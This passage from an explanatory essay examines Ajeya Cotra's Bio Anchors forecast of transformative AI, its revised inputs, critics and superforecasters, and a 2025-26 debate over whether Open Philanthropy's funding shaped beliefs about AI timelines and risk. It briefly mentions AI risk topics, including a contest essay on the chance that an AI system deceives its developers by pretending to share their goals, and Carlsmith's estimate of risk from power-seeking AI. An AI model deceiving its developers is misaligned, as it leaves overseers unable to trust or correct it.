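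Alexander also wrote that putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030, but Crox's post describes two changes, and the new growth rates are only one of them. The growth rates alone move the date from 2040 to late 2034. The other change, cutting the training requirement with 2022 methods from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, alone moves it to 2032. Together they give late 2028, and Crox's mean across his scenarios was 2030.

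He worked out the lower requirement from what AI could do in 2024. He judged that the best systems could automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, and estimated that they had used about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. Davidson had put the gap between AI that can do 1 per cent of tasks and AI that can do all of them at six orders of magnitude. A little over five of those orders remain after 2.5 per cent, which gives a requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP.

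Crox admitted that the 2.5 per cent was hard to ground in data. His evidence included a test by METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, in which models matched human researchers who had about four hours for a task. With more time, people improved much more than the models did. His conservative scenario put full automation in 2036. It assumed that AI could automate only 1 per cent of research tasks, that it had eight orders of magnitude to go, and that progress would slow.

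*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* makes the stronger claim that estimating the training requirement was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Crox's result supports the first point, since changing the requirement moved his date more than Epoch AI's growth rates did. The second is unproven because nobody has yet trained transformative AI, so Crox could only replace Cotra's inference from brains with one from the AI of 2024.

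### Did the critics find it?

Alexander gave most credit to critics who had doubted the algorithmic figure. Nostalgebraist had mentioned the figure only in passing, while arguing mainly about Moore's law. Hobbhahn had recognized in 2022 that it was too low, but his best guess amounted to 1.5 to 1.7 times a year, still far below the measured rate. His forecast date was earlier mostly because he assumed a smaller network.

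Yudkowsky had argued that AGI would come before 2050 because researchers would find a faster way to build it. Alexander thought this reasoning was still sound even though no new paradigm had appeared. Existing methods had produced results sooner than Cotra expected.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* gives Yudkowsky more credit, on the grounds that a shift of the kind he described took place. From 2024, developers got better results by letting a model do more computation while answering a question, which is known as test-time compute. Earlier GPT models had each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4. If a model can improve this much without a matching increase in training compute, a forecast based on training compute alone leaves out an important source of progress.

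A participant in the discussion replied that test-time compute had provided about two years of progress at almost no cost but could not keep doing so, because long answers soon cost more than hiring a person. This reply leaves the model's structure mostly intact, but two years is still a noticeable part of an error of about twenty years, and none of Cotra's inputs covered gains from test-time compute.

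### What superforecasters expected in 2022

Forecasters outside Open Philanthropy also made predictions about Cotra's inputs. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran a tournament with 80 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and 89 experts on catastrophic risks. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their forecasts with Cotra's on hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress. The superforecasters expected far smaller training runs than she did.

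*Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* argues that the tournament's forecasts of computing prices for 2024 and 2030 are inaccurate enough to cast doubt on its longer-range forecasts. Disagreement over how quickly prices would halve also caused much of the difference in the dates the model produced.

A reader in 2022 who used the superforecasters' budget figures instead of Cotra's would therefore have been further from what happened. This counts against the idea that only people close to Open Philanthropy expected slow progress, but it does not settle whether social pressure affected her result. The tournament had no question about the 2020 training requirement, so it provides no independent check on the most influential part of her model.

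### Why the forecast could still be right

In 2026 the world economy was growing far more slowly than the 20 to 30 per cent a year in Cotra's definition of TAI. Slow growth alone would not rule out TAI, because software could meet the definition before people adopted it. Davidson expected AI to take about ten years to go from doing 20 per cent of economic tasks to doing more than 95 per cent, even if it became able to do them all within about three. AI companies could therefore reach AGI, as Davidson defined it, around 2030 while economic growth was still ordinary.

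Cotra's median is also of little use for testing her forecast before 2050. Her spreadsheet gave about a 10 per cent chance of TAI by 2031. If another forecaster had given 50 per cent, TAI arriving by then would favour that forecast by five to one, while TAI not arriving would favour Cotra's by only 1.8 to one.

Crox's figure of 10²⁷ FLOP for the best systems of 2024 assumes the methods of 2022. If methods improve threefold a year, matching those systems with the methods of 2020 would take about 10²⁸ FLOP, the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor. The systems were not TAI, which is mild evidence against that anchor, but Cotra gave it only 5 per cent of the weight. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7 times a year, the largest training run will reach the median of the short horizon anchor in late 2027 and that of the medium horizon anchor in early 2031.

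Cotra's horizon length is how long a model waits for feedback in training, while METR measures how long a task takes a person. Alexander considered the anchor with a horizon of seconds already ruled out because METR had found that AI could do most tasks that take people seconds and some that take hours. But a model can learn from quick feedback and still manage long tasks, as OpenAI's Dota program did. The short horizon anchor therefore can't be ruled out until someone has trained a model with the amount of effective compute it predicts is necessary.

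### Forecasts in 2026

Alexander put most current estimates of AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Later dates came mainly from people who expected existing methods to fail.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, has kept much of Cotra's framework but dropped the comparison with the brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* names her report and Davidson's model among its predecessors. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an AI system will be able to take over the coding work of an AI company. It estimates the effective compute this would take in two ways, from how much AI already speeds up research and from how much revenue AI earns, and combines the two forecasts. Both inputs can be checked every few months, unlike Cotra's brain estimates.

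## The dispute over funding and belief, 2025 to 2026

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the Bio anchors report could not predict when AGI would arrive. On 20 December 2025 he posted a separate complaint about funding on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. He argued that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists around it had held mistaken beliefs about AI, that those beliefs had controlled grants, and that the foundation had promoted them at the expense of better ones. He had been saying this in private, and he wanted people who knew the foundation to correct him before he wrote it up in full.

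### Yudkowsky's charge

The two beliefs Yudkowsky had in mind were that AGI was thirty or more years away and that the chance of AI ruining humanity was below 10 per cent. His examples were Cotra's report and one by Joe Carlsmith, which put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5 per cent. He thought Carlsmith had reached such a low figure by splitting the disaster into stages and multiplying their probabilities. Six stages at 60 per cent each, for instance, give a combined probability of less than 5 per cent.

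Yudkowsky's main evidence that these beliefs controlled funding was his recollection of Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that the two reports represented the foundation's view. By his account, they said MIRI should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly those premises and should address them if it wanted a grant. He gave no date or names, and MIRI had a stake in the matter. If his account is accurate, the staff were telling an applicant which beliefs to argue from, though asking MIRI to persuade someone who expects AGI in 2050 is milder than asking it to agree with that person.

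Yudkowsky said he would change his mind if shown that people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of risk had controlled substantial funds, or that the foundation had put its reputation behind their views. He would not count internal debate, forum posts by mid-level staff, or public statements conceding a 10 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. He compared such statements to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing a 10 per cent chance of sinking within a week, just as others start moving toward the lifeboats.

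When Ben West asked which dates mattered, Yudkowsky answered that only opinions from before ChatGPT's release counted. He argued that after the release, people could express short timelines without losing status. He suspected that the foundation's earlier opinions had been a compromise between the reactions of the people it cared about.

### Grants for an early arrival

The person who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022 replied under the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's post. They said that the ranges in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* best described their thinking in November 2021 and for several years before. By late 2025 they thought TAI was more likely than not to arrive by about 2031. They accepted that the earlier ranges might count as bad timelines, depending on how foreseeable the change had been.

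But they did not think this showed the grants were bad. They had spent a lot of time asking what the foundation should do if it had ten, five or three years left, and making sure it did the most important of those things. They compared this to trading, where a financial trader must decide whether to buy a share and how to hedge the risk, but doesn't need a full forecast of its price.

The former overseer also thought the foundation would often have done worse by following the people with the shortest timelines. Many of those people wanted it to spend more aggressively on alignment research and put less effort into policy. Another common view was that it should try to give away as much money as possible. The former overseer did not wish it had done more of this, even assuming AGI was a year away.

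A funder can expect TAI around 2050 and still direct most of its spending at scenarios in which TAI arrives much sooner. Suppose the funder sees a 15 per cent chance of TAI by 2036, as Cotra did in 2020, and a grant would do ten times as much good if TAI arrives by then, because fewer people will have worked on the problem. The early scenarios then contribute 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 units of expected benefit and the later ones 0.85 × 1 = 0.85, so about 64 per cent of the benefit comes from scenarios the funder considers unlikely. At that probability, the early scenarios contribute more than the later ones whenever the grant is at least six times as useful in them.

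Another commenter said that many of the foundation's staff had reasoned this way and many also had medians of less than thirty years. The commenter believed that most of the AI safety money went to work aimed at earlier dates and higher risks than Yudkowsky had named, and as evidence quoted Karnofsky's 2016 statement about a 10 per cent chance within twenty years.

Yudkowsky had ruled out statements of that kind in advance. But Karnofsky had tied the probability to how the foundation set its priorities, which makes his statement better evidence than a concession alone. His statement is still weak support for the larger claim about where most of the money went. The commenter admitted to backing up only part of the argument, and neither reply listed grants by the AI arrival date they were meant for.

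Yudkowsky answered that when funders mostly expect AI to be far off and harmless but pay for papers just in case, the papers tend to do more harm than good. The commenter asked whether this meant the evidence would not change his mind even if it were true. The question was fair because Yudkowsky had first asked whether short timelines ever determined how money was spent, and was now arguing about whether the money had done any good.

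MIRI's funding may have depended on something besides its views on timelines. One participant recalled that the foundation, explaining a grant to MIRI, said it could have chosen any amount from $500,000 to $1.5 million and had picked the lowest because of the signal it would send. The participant had also heard a rumour that academics had told the foundation's staff that MIRI were cranks. If the foundation kept the grant small to protect its reputation, MIRI might not have received much more by agreeing with Cotra about 2050.

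### Private dates and published ones

Other replies disagreed about what people near the foundation had believed. MacAskill's impression was that they generally expected AI sooner than the Bio anchors report forecast, which is consistent with the dates Ord collected privately in Oxford in 2017. A LessWrong commenter remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people whom the foundation treated as senior advisers on AI. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but asked the audience not to repeat this. They feared others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in without also concluding that it was dangerous.

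If such requests were common, the published record would have made the field's timelines look longer than they were. A newcomer could read Cotra's estimate but not the advisers' earlier ones, and might assume 2050 was the typical view of well-informed people even if nobody at the foundation was promoting it. Another participant wished people would publish hashes of beliefs they have to keep secret. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and publishing it lets the writer prove later what the text said.

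A researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI when it was an Open Philanthropy grantee agreed with part of Yudkowsky's account. The researcher thought a median of about thirty years and a 10 per cent chance of ruin reasonably summarised the foundation's beliefs around 2020, though they left out a lot of detail. But they did not remember the foundation trying to promote those numbers. Of its reports on timing, only Cotra's had a median about thirty years away. Tom Davidson's first estimate was much later and his second much earlier.

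The foundation published Davidson's second model about two months after ChatGPT came out, too late to count under Yudkowsky's rule. Someone who had done much of the engineering replied that Davidson had the basic model in a spreadsheet by December 2021, that he then spent a year adding features, collecting feedback and testing the results, and that the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT's release. The researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI doubted that a badly run organisation could have noticed a change in opinion, reversed its policy and polished a suppressed report in two months.

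The unpublished model is good evidence that the foundation's staff took shorter timelines seriously before ChatGPT made them respectable. It does not meet Yudkowsky's test, because the foundation neither used it to direct grants nor staked its reputation on an earlier date by publishing it.

Owen Cotton-Barratt replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had seen the reports as "earnest attempts by people at OP to figure out what was legit" and to let others examine their reasoning, though he had not simply agreed with them. He thought the writers' jobs at a big funder complicated matters somewhat, but that having such a detailed discussion was much more important. Yudkowsky accepted that they were earnest, but complained that it is very hard to keep what pleases funders and friends from shaping one's beliefs, and that the foundation had not realised how hard.

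A commenter who shared much of Yudkowsky's pessimism about AI still thought he was too harsh on the foundation. Many effective altruists in 2020 had expected AI later than Cotra did, so the report gave them a reason to expect it sooner. Yudkowsky replied to similar points that he probably would not have minded if the foundation had labelled the report as obviously wrong but perhaps worth building on. Cotra's own warnings when she released the draft were much weaker than that.

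Some commenters questioned whether the timelines had been bad. The user titotal pointed out that nobody could know yet, since AGI had not arrived. Matthew Barnett, using Cotra's definition of TAI, put his own median at around 2045. Another commenter inferred a median of 2028 to 2030 for Yudkowsky from a 2017 bet and a December 2022 tweet, neither entirely serious. On that reading, Yudkowsky's forecast would be more accurate than Cotra's only if AI capable of killing everyone and running the economy arrived before 2037. Yudkowsky objected that his real answer to Cotra had been that neither of them knew.

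### The winners of the worldviews contest

Yudkowsky made an easily checked claim about Open Philanthropy's contest for essays that might change its views. He wrote that Open Philanthropy gave all the money to critics arguing for longer timelines and lower risk, as he would have predicted.

*Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) offered $225,000 for six essays on AI timelines or AI risk. It described the contest as a successor to the prize that the FTX Future Fund had announced before the fund collapsed. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023), published that September, listed six winners out of 135 entries.

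One of the two first prizes, each worth $50,000, went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued from interest rates that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within thirty years. The other went to Quintin Pope, who argued that evolution gives no reason to expect a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI's abilities that safety methods don't keep up with. David Wheaton won $37,500 for arguing that an AI system is less than 1 per cent likely, by default, to deceive its developers by pretending to share their goals. The other three winners also wrote about risk.

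In a reply to a commenter, Schukraft said it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the foundation was, because the judges had wanted the best challenges to its views. Yudkowsky was therefore broadly right about risk, but the evidence on timelines comes from a single essay, which received 22 per cent of the prize money. Ted Sanders, who had entered an essay on timelines, was disappointed that five of the six winners had written about risk.

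The foundation also gave $75,000, outside the contest, to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament. The tournament's superforecasters had expected slower progress than Cotra did, so this award fits the pattern Yudkowsky described. Schukraft's explanation does not fully account for the pattern, because someone who expected AI much sooner would also have been challenging the foundation. Hobbhahn did so in an essay listing changes to the Bio anchors model, and the essay did not win.

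The timing is a problem for Yudkowsky. The contest opened in March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT's release, and he had refused to count evidence from that period in the foundation's favour. He also believed ChatGPT had removed the penalty for holding short timelines. If so, a preference for longer timelines in September 2023 would need another explanation. The judges may simply have liked those essays best, and Schukraft acknowledged that a different panel could reasonably have chosen other winners.

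### Did the date come before the inputs?

In his February 2026 essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander attributed the report's error mostly to one input, the rate of algorithmic progress. A commenter replied by suggesting that social pressure had largely determined the conclusion in advance, and that if Cotra had started with the right rate, she would have adjusted other inputs until the date looked reasonable again. The commenter accused her of the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not of deception.

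As evidence, the commenter cited Cotra and Carlsmith, who had both later changed their estimates in the direction that opinion around them was moving. Cotra had attributed her 2022 update more to reflection and conversation than to events. Reflection alone could have moved her either way, so the commenter found it suspicious that she moved with everyone else. But the commenter admitted that both changes came before ChatGPT, which caused the largest shift in opinion.

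Alexander answered that looking into this had made him less inclined to believe it. Cotra had found only one usable study of algorithmic progress, so she had little freedom to choose a different rate, and most of her other inputs turned out roughly right. She had rounded the study's figure down when she could have rounded up, but he thought even rounding up would have left the forecast much too late. He added that anyone can make this accusation about any claim, and that nobody can fully rule it out.

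The commenter replied that Cotra's update gave about five reasons for an earlier date, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. A reasonable version of the model could therefore have given shorter timelines in 2020, regardless of what the study found.

The commenter was right about this, since Cotra had chosen the horizon lengths, the anchor weights and the floors largely by judgement. This shows that she could have adjusted the result to suit other people, but not that she did. She could as easily have lengthened the horizons and arrived at 2070.

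It is also unclear which date would have pleased the people around her, since most economists and machine learning researchers would have preferred a later one, while many of the foundation's advisers expected AI sooner. Comments on an early draft had already led her to move the date earlier. Yudkowsky's idea of a compromise between many people's reactions fits 2050, but it would have fit 2040 or 2060 equally well.

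Yudkowsky suspected that forecasters outside the foundation had felt the same pressure. He wrote that a grantmaker could hire superforecasters and be told that AI had a 1 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A commenter who checked the tournament's results found that the superforecasters had given it at least 5 per cent. They had also predicted that the most expensive training run would cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030, while Cotra had predicted $1 billion for 2025. Forecasters who wanted to agree with Open Philanthropy would have given much higher figures.

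Yudkowsky suggested that the superforecasters might have sensed that the foundation secretly wanted critics even more cautious than itself. The commenter replied that it was just as plausible that the foundation wanted more extreme forecasts, to make its own views look moderate. The foundation had not paid for the tournament, but in December 2022, two months after it ended, the foundation recommended grants of $6.3 million over three years to the institute that ran it. Yudkowsky then conceded that he should move somewhat toward the view that the superforecasters had given an honest but terrible forecast.

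A theory that can explain forecasts both above and below the foundation's is hard to test. The commenter who proposed the social pressure explanation also worried about this, but thought it fairer to suspect a report written at Open Philanthropy than one written independently. Another commenter on Alexander's essay had often tried to correct people's claims by guessing their motives, and found the guesses easy to justify but misleading.

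### Persuasion, trust and tailoring

A person could have arrived at a date near Cotra's because her argument persuaded them, because they trusted her, or because they thought a funder wanted to hear it, and each explanation leads to different predictions.

| | Persuasion by argument | Trust in Cotra | Tailoring to the funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates people give | Spread out, because people change inputs | Close to hers | Close to what they think the funder believes |
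| Response to her move to 2040 | Only people who accept her reasons move | Most move with her | Applicants move if they think the funder has moved |
| Grantees compared with others who know the report equally well | Little difference | Little difference | Grantees are closer to the funder's date |
| Private compared with public views | The same | The same | Public views are closer to the funder's |

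The evidence that the report persuaded people is strongest among those who worked with its model. Kokotajlo and Hobbhahn could each list the inputs they had changed, and both arrived at dates far from Cotra's. A participant in the 2025 discussion remembered Kokotajlo saying in a 2022 talk that he stood on Cotra's shoulders, and Kokotajlo confirmed that he saw his work that way. Another participant thought Kokotajlo was giving her too much credit.

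People also disagreed about how far the argument should have persuaded anyone. The researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI called the approach the worst way to predict timelines except for all the others. Someone replied that a poor argument should change people's minds very little, even if it is the best one available, because poor arguments for 2050 would exist no matter when AGI was due. For example, such an argument might appear 60 per cent of the time if AGI were coming around 2050 and 50 per cent of the time if it were not. A reader who started with a 20 per cent chance of AGI around 2050 should then move only to 23 per cent.

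The researcher thought the report deserved more weight than that and suggested checking its comparison between natural and artificial designs by measuring the gap between them in 1950 and 2000 as well as today. If the gap at each date was about the same for eyes and cameras as for other pairs, applying it to brains and computers would be more convincing.

The many mentions of Cotra in Clarke's survey are consistent with deference based on trust. The researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI thought that some communities had deferred to Open Philanthropy a great deal, but more because its staff had a reputation for thinking well than because they controlled grants. The researcher pointed out that rationalists (the community around LessWrong) also deferred heavily to Yudkowsky, and that both groups underestimated their deference. Yudkowsky did not head a large foundation, so this kind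 of influence does not require money.

Reactions to the contest suggest that the foundation's approval also had influence. Zach Stein-Perlman worried that people would defer to its choice of winners because of its high status, although the judges had said they did not endorse every argument. Schukraft had asked researchers not to treat the list as a guide to the foundation's tastes. These warnings show that people expected deference, but not whether it would come from trust in the judges or hope of a grant.

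The most direct evidence for tailoring is Yudkowsky's memory of what the staff told him about MIRI's funding. The researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI recalled that a staff member had refused to share a belief with the researcher's group because the foundation did not want grantees to fit their views too closely to its own. This shows that the foundation knew of the danger. The researcher found the refusal frustrating and insisted that the group would not have just adopted the belief, but acknowledged that some researchers might have conformed anyway.

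A commenter in the forum thread that lukeprog started raised a comparable concern about politics, arguing that Good Ventures' limited willingness to fund right-of-centre organisations gave founders a large incentive to avoid such work. This makes it plausible that people respond to a funder's known preferences, although the argument did not address timelines.

Applicants tailor their proposals to what they think the funder wants. Staff may have been looking for projects that would help if AI arrived within ten years, while an applicant who had seen only Cotra's report may have assumed the staff wanted plans for 2050. The staff's accounts of their grants and Yudkowsky's account of the pressure on applicants could therefore both be true.

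The funder might also have chosen people who already agreed with it, so grantees could share its views without having changed their minds. When a participant asked why funders' attitudes would affect what sincere researchers wrote, Yudkowsky blamed both this kind of selection and researchers' awareness of where their money came from. He had no estimate of how much each contributed. To separate the two effects, someone would need to know what grantees believed before they first applied.

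Cotra's update in August 2022 gave researchers a chance to compare the three explanations. They could have asked grantees and other people familiar with the report for their dates before and after the update, in private as well as in public, and asked anyone whose date changed why. Clarke's survey, which began two months later, did not ask about funding or dates.
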